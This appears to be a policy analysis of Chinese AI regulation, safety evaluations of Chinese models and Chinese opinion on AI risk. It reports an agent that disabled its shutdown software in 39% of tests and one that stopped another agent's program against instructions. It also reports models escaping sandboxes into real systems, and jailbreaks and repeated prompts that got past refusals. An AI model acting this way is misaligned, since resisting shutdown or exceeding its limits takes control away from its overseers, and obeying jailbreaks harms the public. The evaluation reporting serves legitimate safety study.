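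The economic argument probably matters most in Beijing. Shivam (2026) explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that businesses that run a model themselves have more control over their data and costs. According to ChinaTalk, openness has won Chinese developers trust and users around the world but cost them some revenue. Colville describes openness as a key part of the leadership's AI strategy. The commerce ministry promises easier technology exports to fellow members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

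Officials and developers also acknowledge the danger. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, a commentary in the state-run *Global Times*, argues that risk comes from the uncontrolled spread of cutting-edge technology. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, expects models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, to become strong enough to do real harm. The security firm CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

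One precaution is to leave hacking material out of the training data. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI, calls this a good balance between cost and effectiveness but says no method removes the risk completely.

The two sides disagree more about the timing of inspection than about its usefulness. If a researcher finds a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer can publish a safer version but cannot withdraw the first. Inspection would do more good before release, but outsiders usually have no access to the weights then. A developer could first give the weights to a few trusted testers, which would keep some of the benefit of openness while the developer could still call off the release.

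Some also think that only a serious incident would change Beijing's support for open weights. Events in October 2026 partly support this view, since the ministry promised automatic licences for open-sourcing in the same month that CrowdStrike reported the attacks. But officials proposed the ban on malicious-code technology without waiting for a catastrophe, so they may be willing to restrict particular abilities while still supporting openness. An incident might also be hard to trace to a Chinese model, because an attacker who runs a private copy leaves no logs with the developer. And if Beijing banned new releases in response, the copies already downloaded would still work.

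## What safety tests of Chinese models show

If China's rules affect what companies build, their models should behave differently. Outsiders can check this by questioning a company's public chatbot, filters included, or by running the downloaded weights without the filters. The filing rules apply to the public service, but the American and British governments have mostly tested the weights, so a bad result in their tests does not prove that the Chinese service would fail in the same way.

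AIR-Bench 2024 was an early attempt to compare models with the rules. It is a benchmark based on the risk categories in government regulations and company policies. None of the models it tested fully complied with the categories in Chinese rules, but those models are now long out of date.

### Openly harmful requests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks in September 2025. Some tests used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's training to refuse. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests in these tests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those running on the American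 models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

CAISI has a stake in results like these. It has instructions to assess "adversary" AI systems, and the commerce secretary used the announcement to declare that American AI dominates. But CAISI used R1-0528 for the comparison, which was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* describes a less formal test from December 2025 that included a hosted service. Its researchers used English-language jailbreaks to get instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and napalm from DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max in about five minutes. They repeated the test on DeepSeek's own website, where the company's risk control system was presumably running. OpenAI closed their accounts after a single such prompt. The article gives no success rate, but even a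 few successes show a serious gap in the filters, in an area where Chinese rules require providers to stop illegal content.

A newer Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, did much better. In July 2026 CAISI gave it 30 clearly malicious cyber requests, first in plain form and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of them both times. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones.

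CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters, but tested the American models with their developers' filters on. This comparison is fair for a company deciding which model to run itself, but less fair as a measure of Chinese regulation, because Z.ai's public chatbot in China has filters too. GLM-5.2 also appeared more resistant than the other Chinese models in the same tests. All the Chinese developers work under the same rules, so their own choices must explain much of that difference.

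### Hacking

CAICT, the research institute under the industry ministry, has published the most detailed Chinese evaluation of this risk. It tested 15 open-source coding models in 2025 on writing code from a description, rewriting existing code and explaining code. ChinAI lists nine of the models as Alibaba's, four as Zhipu's (now Z.ai) and two as DeepSeek's. CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable", its safest category.

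Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced prompt attacks and resisted 53.7% of malicious rewriting tasks.

CAICT did not say which model received which rating. Two models came from DeepSeek and two were rated high risk, but nothing published shows that they were the same two. A company choosing a coding model therefore cannot use the ratings to avoid the high-risk ones, and their developers face no public pressure to fix them. The test does show that a state-affiliated institute can measure hacking risks.

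The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It gave them 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models in most of 2025.

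When UK AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, and the testers got past these refusals by repeating the request a few times. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01* summarises this finding as users only having to ask again. That is accurate for the model as UK AISI ran it, but UK AISI did not use DeepSeek's own service, so the finding does not apply to any filters on that service.

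UK AISI estimates that one full attempt on the simulated network costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at advertised prices. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. However, more attempts would not help with a step that the model cannot do at all, and V4-Pro got less far than Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model.

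In the same month UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, a week after its launch and before Moonshot had released the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones" (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
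| Complete attacks on "The Last Ones" | 1 of 10 | Not reported | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |
| Browser-engine flaws turned into full control of the program (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

The zero for GLM-5.2 in the last row comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's single complete attack shows that it can take over a small, weakly defended network if someone gives it a way in. Ten attempts are too few to estimate how often it would succeed, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

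The American models in the table are more capable, but the testers had switched off the models' system-level safeguards to measure what they could do. The public versions have those safeguards on. Kimi K3 attempted the attacks with its safeguards in place. GLM-5.2 behaved similarly in CAISI's July test, where it refused none of ten tasks that required it to build an exploit step by step. It did refuse most requests that stated a malicious purpose. Its training seems to have taught it to recognise criminal wording, which an attacker can leave out.

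Developers and outside evaluators can reach different estimates of a model's capability. DeepSeek's results for V4 Pro suggested that it was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put the gap at about eight months, using benchmarks it had chosen in advance, some of them unpublished. CAISI's evaluation did not test safeguards.

### Moonshot's change to its training data

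In October 2026 Moonshot tried to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's dangerous hacking ability by removing cyberattack material from its training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal erased about a sixth of the new model's gain and left it still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

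No published rule required this. The binding rules imposed no duties based on a model's capabilities, and the commerce ministry's export ban on AI attack tools, proposed a week before the release, was still a draft. Moonshot probably made the decision before the ban was proposed, since a week is very little time to change a large model's training data. It may have expected the ban or received a private request from officials, but the change is best counted as voluntary.

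It is unclear how long the effect would last in a model whose weights people can download and train further. In October UK AISI published a study of the same technique in open-weight protein models. Removing data worked and did little damage to other abilities, but further training could sometimes reverse the effect. Hacking knowledge may be easier to put back than specialised biological data, because much of it is freely available online.

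### Biology, honesty and shutdown

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers more kinds of catastrophic risk than the government's tests do. It uses existing benchmarks to score capability and safety separately, and calculates a risk index for each domain. Its first results, in November 2025, showed that the highest index rose over a year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemistry. An index can rise because models have become more capable, even if their safeguards are no worse.

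Safeguards performed poorly across the industry. *10 key insights* reports that only 15% of the models refused more than 80% of harmful biology questions in one benchmark, while 35% refused fewer than 20%. The models did somewhat better on a similar chemistry test. In a test with 31 jailbreak methods, only OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models consistently scored above 80 out of 100. On a test of honesty, only four models, Chinese or foreign, scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50.

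The risk indices of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose and then fell in the cyber, biological and chemical domains, while Tencent's Hunyuan became steadily riskier in biology. Regulation probably did not cause the declines, since the filing tests did not cover abilities in these domains and Tencent was subject to the same rules.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. Version 2.0 of the platform, released on 19 July, showed risk indices several times higher and several models past a key threshold. Some of the increase may come from changes to the platform rather than to the models.

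CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 supports the finding on biology. The model answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI graded whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the details were correct, so a confident wrong answer would count as dangerous even though it might be useless to someone trying to make a pathogen.

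The most direct evidence on loss of control comes from Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety company that ran 34 evaluations of an agent powered by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that when the agent was warned that shutdown was near, it disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when the agent was explicitly told to allow the shutdown. In another test, it stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, although it had been told not to interfere with it.

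Fangcun received no money or special access from DeepSeek. It used the company's public programming interface, so any safeguards on that interface did not prevent this behaviour. Filters reduced such attempts in Concordia AI's earlier test of a DeepSeek model, but the scenarios may have differed too much for a direct comparison. Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it could behave better or worse in normal use.

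DeepSeek has since paid for an outside assessment, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in November. The two sides agreed a fee in advance that did not depend on the outcome. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings. These are good terms, but DeepSeek still chose the tester and the model, both of which an official inspector could choose instead.

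### How companies score on safety practice

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies rather than models. For the summer edition, seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The table shows the overall grade and the grades for three of the six areas.

| Company | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
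| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | D |
| Meta | D+ | D- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | F | F |
| xAI | F | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The grades depend partly on what companies publish, so a company that tests its models in private can score badly. They also don't reflect recent changes, such as DeepSeek's summary of its risk policy and the assessment it commissioned from Concordia AI.

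All three Chinese companies got their best grade for current harms, the area closest to the filing tests. They failed in risk assessment and in existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping very advanced AI under control. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms, although Meta got a higher grade overall.

### Does regulation explain the difference?

The table compares results for risks the filing tests cover with results for risks they leave out. The figures come from different tests, so they show only broad differences.

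| Risk | In the filing tests? | Chinese models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | Yes, in detail | Refused 86% of requests for help with lawful politics in China | American models refused 23% |
| Openly harmful requests | Yes, as illegal content | R1-0528 complied with 94% under a jailbreak; GLM-5.2 refused most | American models complied with 8% under a jailbreak |
| Building an exploit step by step | No | GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks; safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 | American developers add safeguards to public versions |
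| Sensitive biology | No specific test | GLM-5.2 answered often and in detail | American models answered much less |
| Resisting shutdown | No | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39% of tests after a warning | Some American models also did so |

Regulation is the most likely explanation for the political results. In another evaluation, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI treats a high score as a fault, whereas Chinese regulators might treat it as compliance. General caution would not vary so much by language. Chinese training data could explain part of the difference because it contains more official views, but that is a result of state control over the media.

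The case is much weaker for openly harmful requests. In 2025 the American models resisted jailbreaks far better than DeepSeek's, even though their developers faced no comparable filing system, so a developer can build good safeguards without one. The filing tests can also miss this weakness, since a model that refuses direct questions may still answer them when jailbroken.

Chinese models may do poorly on risks the rules don't cover for reasons other than the lack of a rule. Existential safety was the weakest area across the whole industry in the Future of Life Institute's index, and the stagnation that Concordia AI reported in May was a general trend. Developers everywhere find it easier to train a model to refuse a forbidden question than to make an agent behave well through a long task. Chinese regulators may also have started with the risks that were easiest to test, in which case the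 models would do better on those risks even if the rules had no effect.

The index's grades allow a rough check on whether the rules have an effect. On its scale, an F counts as 0, a D- as 0.7 and a C- as 1.7. The three Chinese companies average about 1.4 on current harms, while the three weakest Western companies (Meta, xAI and Mistral) average about 0.2. All six failed on existential safety. The Chinese companies therefore did better than similarly weak competitors on current harms, which their government regulates, but not on existential safety, which it doesn't. One would expect this pattern if the rules had an effect.

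This is suggestive, but six companies are a very small sample. The comparison may also be partly circular. According to the Future of Life Institute, each Chinese company's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment", so the experts may have given credit for the rules rather than for safer models.

A change in the filing tests would provide better evidence of regulation's effect. If the CAC adds questions about hacking, as Sheehan expects, testers could give Chinese and foreign models the same tasks before and after the change. They would need to test both the hosted service and the bare weights, and include biology questions that the new rule does not cover. If only the Chinese models became safer, and only on hacking, regulation would be the likely cause.

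## How officials, experts, companies and the public see AI risk

Chinese regulators test chatbots thoroughly for political content but hardly at all for loss of control. This may be because few people in China worry about losing control of AI, or because many do but have not yet turned the worry into rules. ChinaTalk describes two common claims that treat the country as if it had a single opinion. One is that China is "intrinsically less concerned about AI risk", and the other is that it is now "safety-pilled", or converted to the cause of AI safety.

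### Officials

Chinese policymakers mostly see AI as a powerful technology that the state can govern. According to a Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia, they expect technical standards, regulation and state oversight to contain the risks, while Americans argue more about whether AI could threaten humanity. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, thinks experts in the two countries largely agree on what the risks are and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised".

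President Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time in July 2026. In his opening speech (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*), he called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI is "always under human control". He also wanted governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He encouraged open source and compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with both speed and stability.

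Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference contained his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. In January he had given the Politburo, the party's top leadership, a similar warning about future technologies in general. Arcesati doubts that the speech shows concern about alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. "Controllable" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a modest but real shift and connects it with the progress of Chinese models. While those models lagged behind, officials could treat the safety of foundation models as a distant problem.

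Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* reports that the cyberspace official Wang Lihong listed five challenges on 1 September: flaws in the technology itself, control of advanced models, agents, misuse, and "technological hegemony". On control, Wang described models that had bypassed their sandboxes during safety tests and entered real outside systems. On hegemony, Wang accused some countries of publishing misleading test reports to discredit other countries' models. An official who believes this may dismiss a foreign test even when it finds a real fault.

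Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gave priority to political risks in his essay of 13 September, which appeared in a magazine run by the CAC. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, counts six major risks in the essay, beginning with threats to "our political security, institutional security, and ideological security". Chen feared that hostile forces would use AI to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. In Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of a fake video in which Xi makes an announcement he never made.

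Chen also named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but did not allege that anyone had used them against China. He warned that Chinese users were leaking sensitive data by entering it into foreign AI products. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he wanted a national platform to monitor AI risks and faster work on specific laws for AI research, development and use. He still supported AI development, describing innovation as the "primary driving force" and security as the "baseline requirement" in Cowhig's translation, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026).

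Illegal and harmful content came under the fourth of Wang's five challenges but was the first risk Chen listed. The order of a list is weak evidence of priorities, but both orders fit the speakers' jobs. Wang, as a cybersecurity regulator, has to deal with models that break into networks, while Chen's ministry exists to protect the party's rule.

### Foreign and domestic audiences

Xi was speaking to foreigners and Chinese officials. He offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint China often makes about American export controls. Two months later, Chen treated AI as a national security matter in fields from espionage to warfare.

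The difference is clearest in how Chinese sources described the American models that escaped from tests in summer 2026. Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026), written for English-language readers, acknowledged the danger but gave a whole section to suspicions of commercial hype. It quoted a computer scientist at Imperial College London who said that OpenAI's warning about its model "conveniently serves as an ad for it". Three weeks later Wang, a regulator, cited the same kind of incident to a Chinese audience as a sign that advanced models could escape control, so Wang probably did not consider the incidents advertising.

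Domestic policy texts are usually better evidence than speeches to foreigners because Chinese agencies and companies have to work with them. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) concludes that version 2.0 of TC260's Framework was mainly for domestic use, although its official English translation suggested a foreign audience. TC260 published the text during China's own Cybersecurity Week rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, and the first version had already led to Chinese standards. The Framework warned that terrorists could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI, and it proposed circuit breakers for extreme situations. TC260 probably did not include these passages just to impress foreign readers.

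China's part in safety diplomacy is harder to interpret, because a government can join such talks without being very worried about the risks. At the first official talks between the United States and China on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks. The Carnegie Endowment reports that China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a participant in the Biden administration's effort recalls that Beijing was unreceptive to the subject at first, but became willing to discuss it after seeing that the world expected leadership from the two countries and that talking had little downside.

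Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, saw Chen's essay as a message to Washington as well as a domestic text. He told the New York Times, in the article that Infobae republished, that the essay drew a red line before the talks between the two governments. In his reading, Beijing would not trade political security or control of its data for a safety agreement.

### The answer to calls for a slowdown

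On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in an essay that AI was advancing faster than its safeguards. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* reports that he proposed coordination between companies, the United States and other democracies. He also called for tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a rival's model. The Brussels Times' opinion article *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* quotes his aim of keeping the democracies' lead "as large as possible".

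Chinese replies came within three days. The Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". China Daily described the appeals by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and compared them to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, criticised "fearmongering" on 14 September. He was milder the next day, when he called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and pointed to Framework 3.0, which had come out the day before, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

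Most of these objections are about who proposed the slowdown and on what terms. Beijing would have disliked a plan that tightened export controls on China, however dangerous AI was. According to the Trivium China Podcast's summary of her view, Kendra Schaefer thinks China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. The rejection is therefore poor evidence that Chinese officials think the danger is imaginary.

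But none of these replies included a counter-proposal to slow down on equal terms. One would expect such a proposal from a government whose main fear was loss of control. A slowdown now would also limit China just as its advantages are growing. According to the Brussels Times article, Chinese developers are catching up and China is adding electricity supply much faster than the United States. President Trump rejected the warnings too, so Beijing never had to decide whether to accept a mutual pause.

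### Experts

Chinese experts who fear a catastrophe from AI are easy to find, and they include senior scientists. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements from both countries. In one, computer scientists at Peking University wrote that the default result of an intelligence explosion would "inevitably be catastrophic". Wasil and Durgin found the Chinese statements by searching for terms such as "existential risk" and did not try to represent the whole debate, so their collection does not show how common such fears are.

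Advocates can also make a statement sound stronger than it was. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, introduces Xi's July speech as a warning that AI could escape human control. Xi asked for measures to prevent loss of control, which implies it is possible, but he did not say how likely it was.

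Some experts who warn of catastrophe have access to the leadership. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that summer that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. In November 2025 about 40 Chinese and foreign experts, co-led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wrote a report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. The report described risks to "even human survival" and proposed international emergency procedures for halting a model's deployment. However, Concordia AI noted that the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI, and concluded that experts, rather than political leaders, were driving the discussion.

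The same month, the state research institute CAICT published a report that placed loss of control much lower. CAICT ranked risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave data leaks from chatbots in certain industries medium priority because they are likely but not very severe. It rated the risk that human-level AI escapes control or becomes self-aware "medium-low", because it considered the potential harm very high but the near-term likelihood and the maturity of the technology low.

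This method marks down distant risks twice. A system that nobody has built loses points for being unlikely to cause harm soon and again for being technologically immature, which are two of the three criteria. Multiplying severity by likelihood can give a different ranking. A 1% chance of an accident that kills a million people means 10,000 expected deaths, the same as an accident that is certain to kill 10,000. CAICT's ranking is sensible for an agency that has to decide what to inspect this year, and the report also recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. CAICT wrote the report before the sandbox escapes of 2026 and added frontier risks to its own safety benchmark three months later.

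The report did not discuss biological or chemical weapons, although CAICT's president had earlier stressed their importance. Other scholars have discussed them. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, warned that someone could remove a model's safeguards by further training and then use the model to obtain or reconstruct dangerous biological material.

Many experts have more immediate concerns. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, experts and people in industry mainly discuss American chip restrictions, filing, content compliance, companion chatbots and copyright. Some ask why the United States presents itself as the leader on AI safety when it lacks even a basic federal framework.

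Legal scholars disagree about how far the law should go. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led one of the draft AI laws, opposes developing AI first and regulating it later. Zhou wants the State Council to be able to suspend the development or use of particular high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Zou Xuegeng of China University of Political Science and Law is more restrained. In *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, translated by Cowhig (2026), Zou approves of the amended Cybersecurity Law because it neither treats AI simply as a risk to contain nor exempts it from regulation. Zhi Zhenfeng's fear that an early general law would consist of empty principles is another argument for restraint.

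Zou's examples are face-swapping and voice cloning, where courts can compensate a victim afterwards. The case for restraint is strong for such harms, but it does not resolve Zhou's concern about a disaster that nobody could repair. Zhou concedes that Chinese legal scholars have not agreed on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

### Companies and the money for safety work

The heads of leading Chinese developers have begun to talk about more distant risks. An article from CISS, Tsinghua University's international security centre, reports that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai have both discussed human-level AI in public and emphasised safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Their companies have also taken some steps, with Z.ai delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks and DeepSeek releasing a summary of its risk policy. But the low rate of published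 safety results described earlier suggests that most releases get much less attention to safety.

Staffing is harder to judge from outside. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had set up a new safety department. This could be a serious commitment or a reorganisation of people who already filtered content. Knowing how large the department is and whether it can delay a release would help show which.

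ChinaTalk finds that independent Chinese AI safety groups have almost no funding. It estimates that Western donors give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety. China has 539 billionaires, but the law limits what donors can do. The Charity Law of 2016 puts charities under the leadership of the Communist Party, and most donations go to approved causes such as health and education. Another 2016 law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and puts them under the supervision of the public security authorities. After it passed, many Chinese nonprofits went from getting 80–90% of their money from abroad to getting 80–90% of it from within China.

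Chinese charities received about $21 billion in total in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Western spending on AI safety equals roughly 0.04% to 0.11% of the American total. If Chinese donors gave the same share of their total, AI safety would receive about $9 million to $23 million a year. The comparison is rough because the Western estimate includes spending outside the United States, but funding could still differ greatly even if Chinese donors cared just as much about AI risk.

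The state has taken on much of China's AI safety work. Shanghai AI Laboratory has a dedicated safety programme and accounts for about a tenth of the papers in Concordia AI's database of Chinese research on frontier safety. Its head, Zhou Bowen, also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety standards. CnAISDA, the counterpart to foreign safety institutes, has no staff or budget of its own and relies on people employed at its member institutions. ChinaTalk argues that such a system leaves little room for ideas that officials do not yet consider important. It describes concern about AI risk as "more of a hobby" in China, whereas graduates in San Francisco or London can make a well-paid career of it.

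ChinaTalk concludes that the main obstacle is material rather than ideological. That is convincing for independent groups but less so for developers. A company that can raise US$4 billion in one share sale can afford to hire safety researchers, and charity law does not stop it from doing so. If its safety team is small, the more likely reasons are competition and the lack of a rule requiring a larger one.

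### The public

International surveys consistently find that people in China are more positive about AI than people in the West. The figures in the table come from four articles: *Trust in AI far higher in China than West, poll shows* (2025), on an Edelman poll; The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?*, which cites KPMG; Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, which cites Stanford University's AI Index; and South China Morning Post's *Less than 10% of Chinese public worried about AI destroying jobs* (2026), on a University College London survey.

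| Survey | Subject of the question | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman, November 2025 | Trust in AI | 87% trust it | Brazil 67%, Germany 39%, UK 36%, US 32% |
| KPMG, 2025, 47 countries | Benefits compared with risks | 69% say the benefits are greater | Not given here |
| AI Index, 2026 | Benefit compared with harm | More than 85% see more benefit | US less than 45% |
| University College London, 2026 | Effect on jobs | Less than 10% worry about fewer openings | Not given here |

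KPMG's and the AI Index's results for China differ by at least 16 percentage points, although they measure almost the same thing. The wording of the questions may explain much of the gap. If only one questionnaire let people answer that benefits and risks are about equal, many cautious respondents would be counted differently in the two surveys.

None of the four questions is about catastrophe, and someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still want strict rules for it. The Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* describes a 2024 survey that asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities more directly about risk. About 85% agreed that the government should regulate AI, and 61% thought AI would not be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Surveillance ranked first among the students' concerns,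 misinformation second and existential risk third. These students are far from typical of the population, though many will have influential jobs.

In an earlier Chinese poll by the Center for Long-Term AI, support for AI safety measures varied widely with the proposal. *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* reports that 27.4% supported a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Another 5.65% wanted a six-month pause in all research on large models, while 90.81% agreed that every large model used in social services should have a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework. A writer could therefore make the Chinese public look relaxed or worried by choosing which result to quote.

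Self-censorship may make the answers more positive. The government promotes AI as a source of growth, so criticizing AI can feel political. Pollsters can estimate this effect with a list experiment. They show half the respondents three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus "I am afraid of where AI is heading". People report only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.5 and 1.8, about 30% agree with the added statement, although no individual has admitted it. The students ranked surveillance first even though it is a sensitive subject, which suggests that self-censorship is not total.

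Censorship can also change opinions before people are polled. The blog New Savanna (2026) quotes a New York Times report that censors removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and that state media compared taxi drivers' fears for their jobs to the Luddite movement. People who rarely see bad news about AI may be sincerely optimistic. Asterisk adds that optimism and fear can look the same from outside in people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s. A worker who rushes to learn an AI tool may be excited about it or afraid of being left behind.

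International polls often recruit people through online panels, which can overrepresent AI users. Chen put the number of users in China at more than 500 million in June 2026, or about 36% of the population. If 90% of users and 60% of other people were positive about AI, the true national figure would be about 71%, but a panel made up of 80% users would give 84%.

Translation adds another uncertainty, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A question about "AI safety" may make one person think of leaked data and another of a machine that nobody can stop. "Trust" is ambiguous in any language, because people may trust the technology itself or the government's ability to control it. These ambiguities make small differences between countries unreliable, but their effect would have to be very large to explain all of Edelman's 55-point gap between China and the United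 States.

### Is China untroubled or deeply concerned?

Domestic evidence contradicts the claim that China is untroubled by AI risk. Wang's warning and the passages on weapons and loss of control in TC260's Framework were not aimed mainly at foreigners, and Chen wanted new laws and a monitoring system. People who expect benefits from AI also support regulating it, so the public's optimism does not support the claim either.

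The claim that China is deeply concerned about AI risk is weak because the government has given nothing up to reduce that risk. Xi and Trump met in Washington in late September 2026. Sam Bresnick of CSET reports in *Triumph or Procrastination?*, published by War on the Rocks, that the two sides agreed on a dialogue about AI risk and a way to notify each other of national security incidents, but that neither was interested in slowing development. He adds that Beijing is optimistic about managing near-term risks and suspects that American talk of safety is meant to keep China in second place. Sheehan and Singer had judged a year earlier that China gave development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice", and since then its rhetoric has changed more than its practice.

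The two claims may disagree partly because their evidence comes from different times. CAICT's ranking and all four international surveys date from before July 2026, while Xi's speech and the warnings by Wang and Chen came in roughly the ten weeks after mid-July. Official concern about loss of control has probably grown, but it still ranks below economic development and the party's political security. If officials held back a leading Chinese model because it failed a test of dangerous abilities, that would be better evidence of deep concern.

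## Why some risks become enforced law and others stay guidance

In Framework 2.0 of September 2025, TC260 warned that people could become emotionally dependent on human-like chatbots and that they could lose control of advanced AI. By the following July, a regulation with fines covered dependence on chatbots, but the government had addressed loss of control only through guidance, a point for ethics committees to consider and a plan for a standard. However, officials had begun regulating dependence before Framework 2.0, because Article 10 of the Interim Measures had required action against minors' over-reliance since 2023.

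| Date | Emotional dependence | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | | Framework 1.0 lists it as a future risk |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 lists it | Framework 2.0 makes its prevention a principle |
| December 2025 | CAC publishes draft measures | |
| April 2026 | Five agencies issue the final measures | Ethics review measures include controllability |
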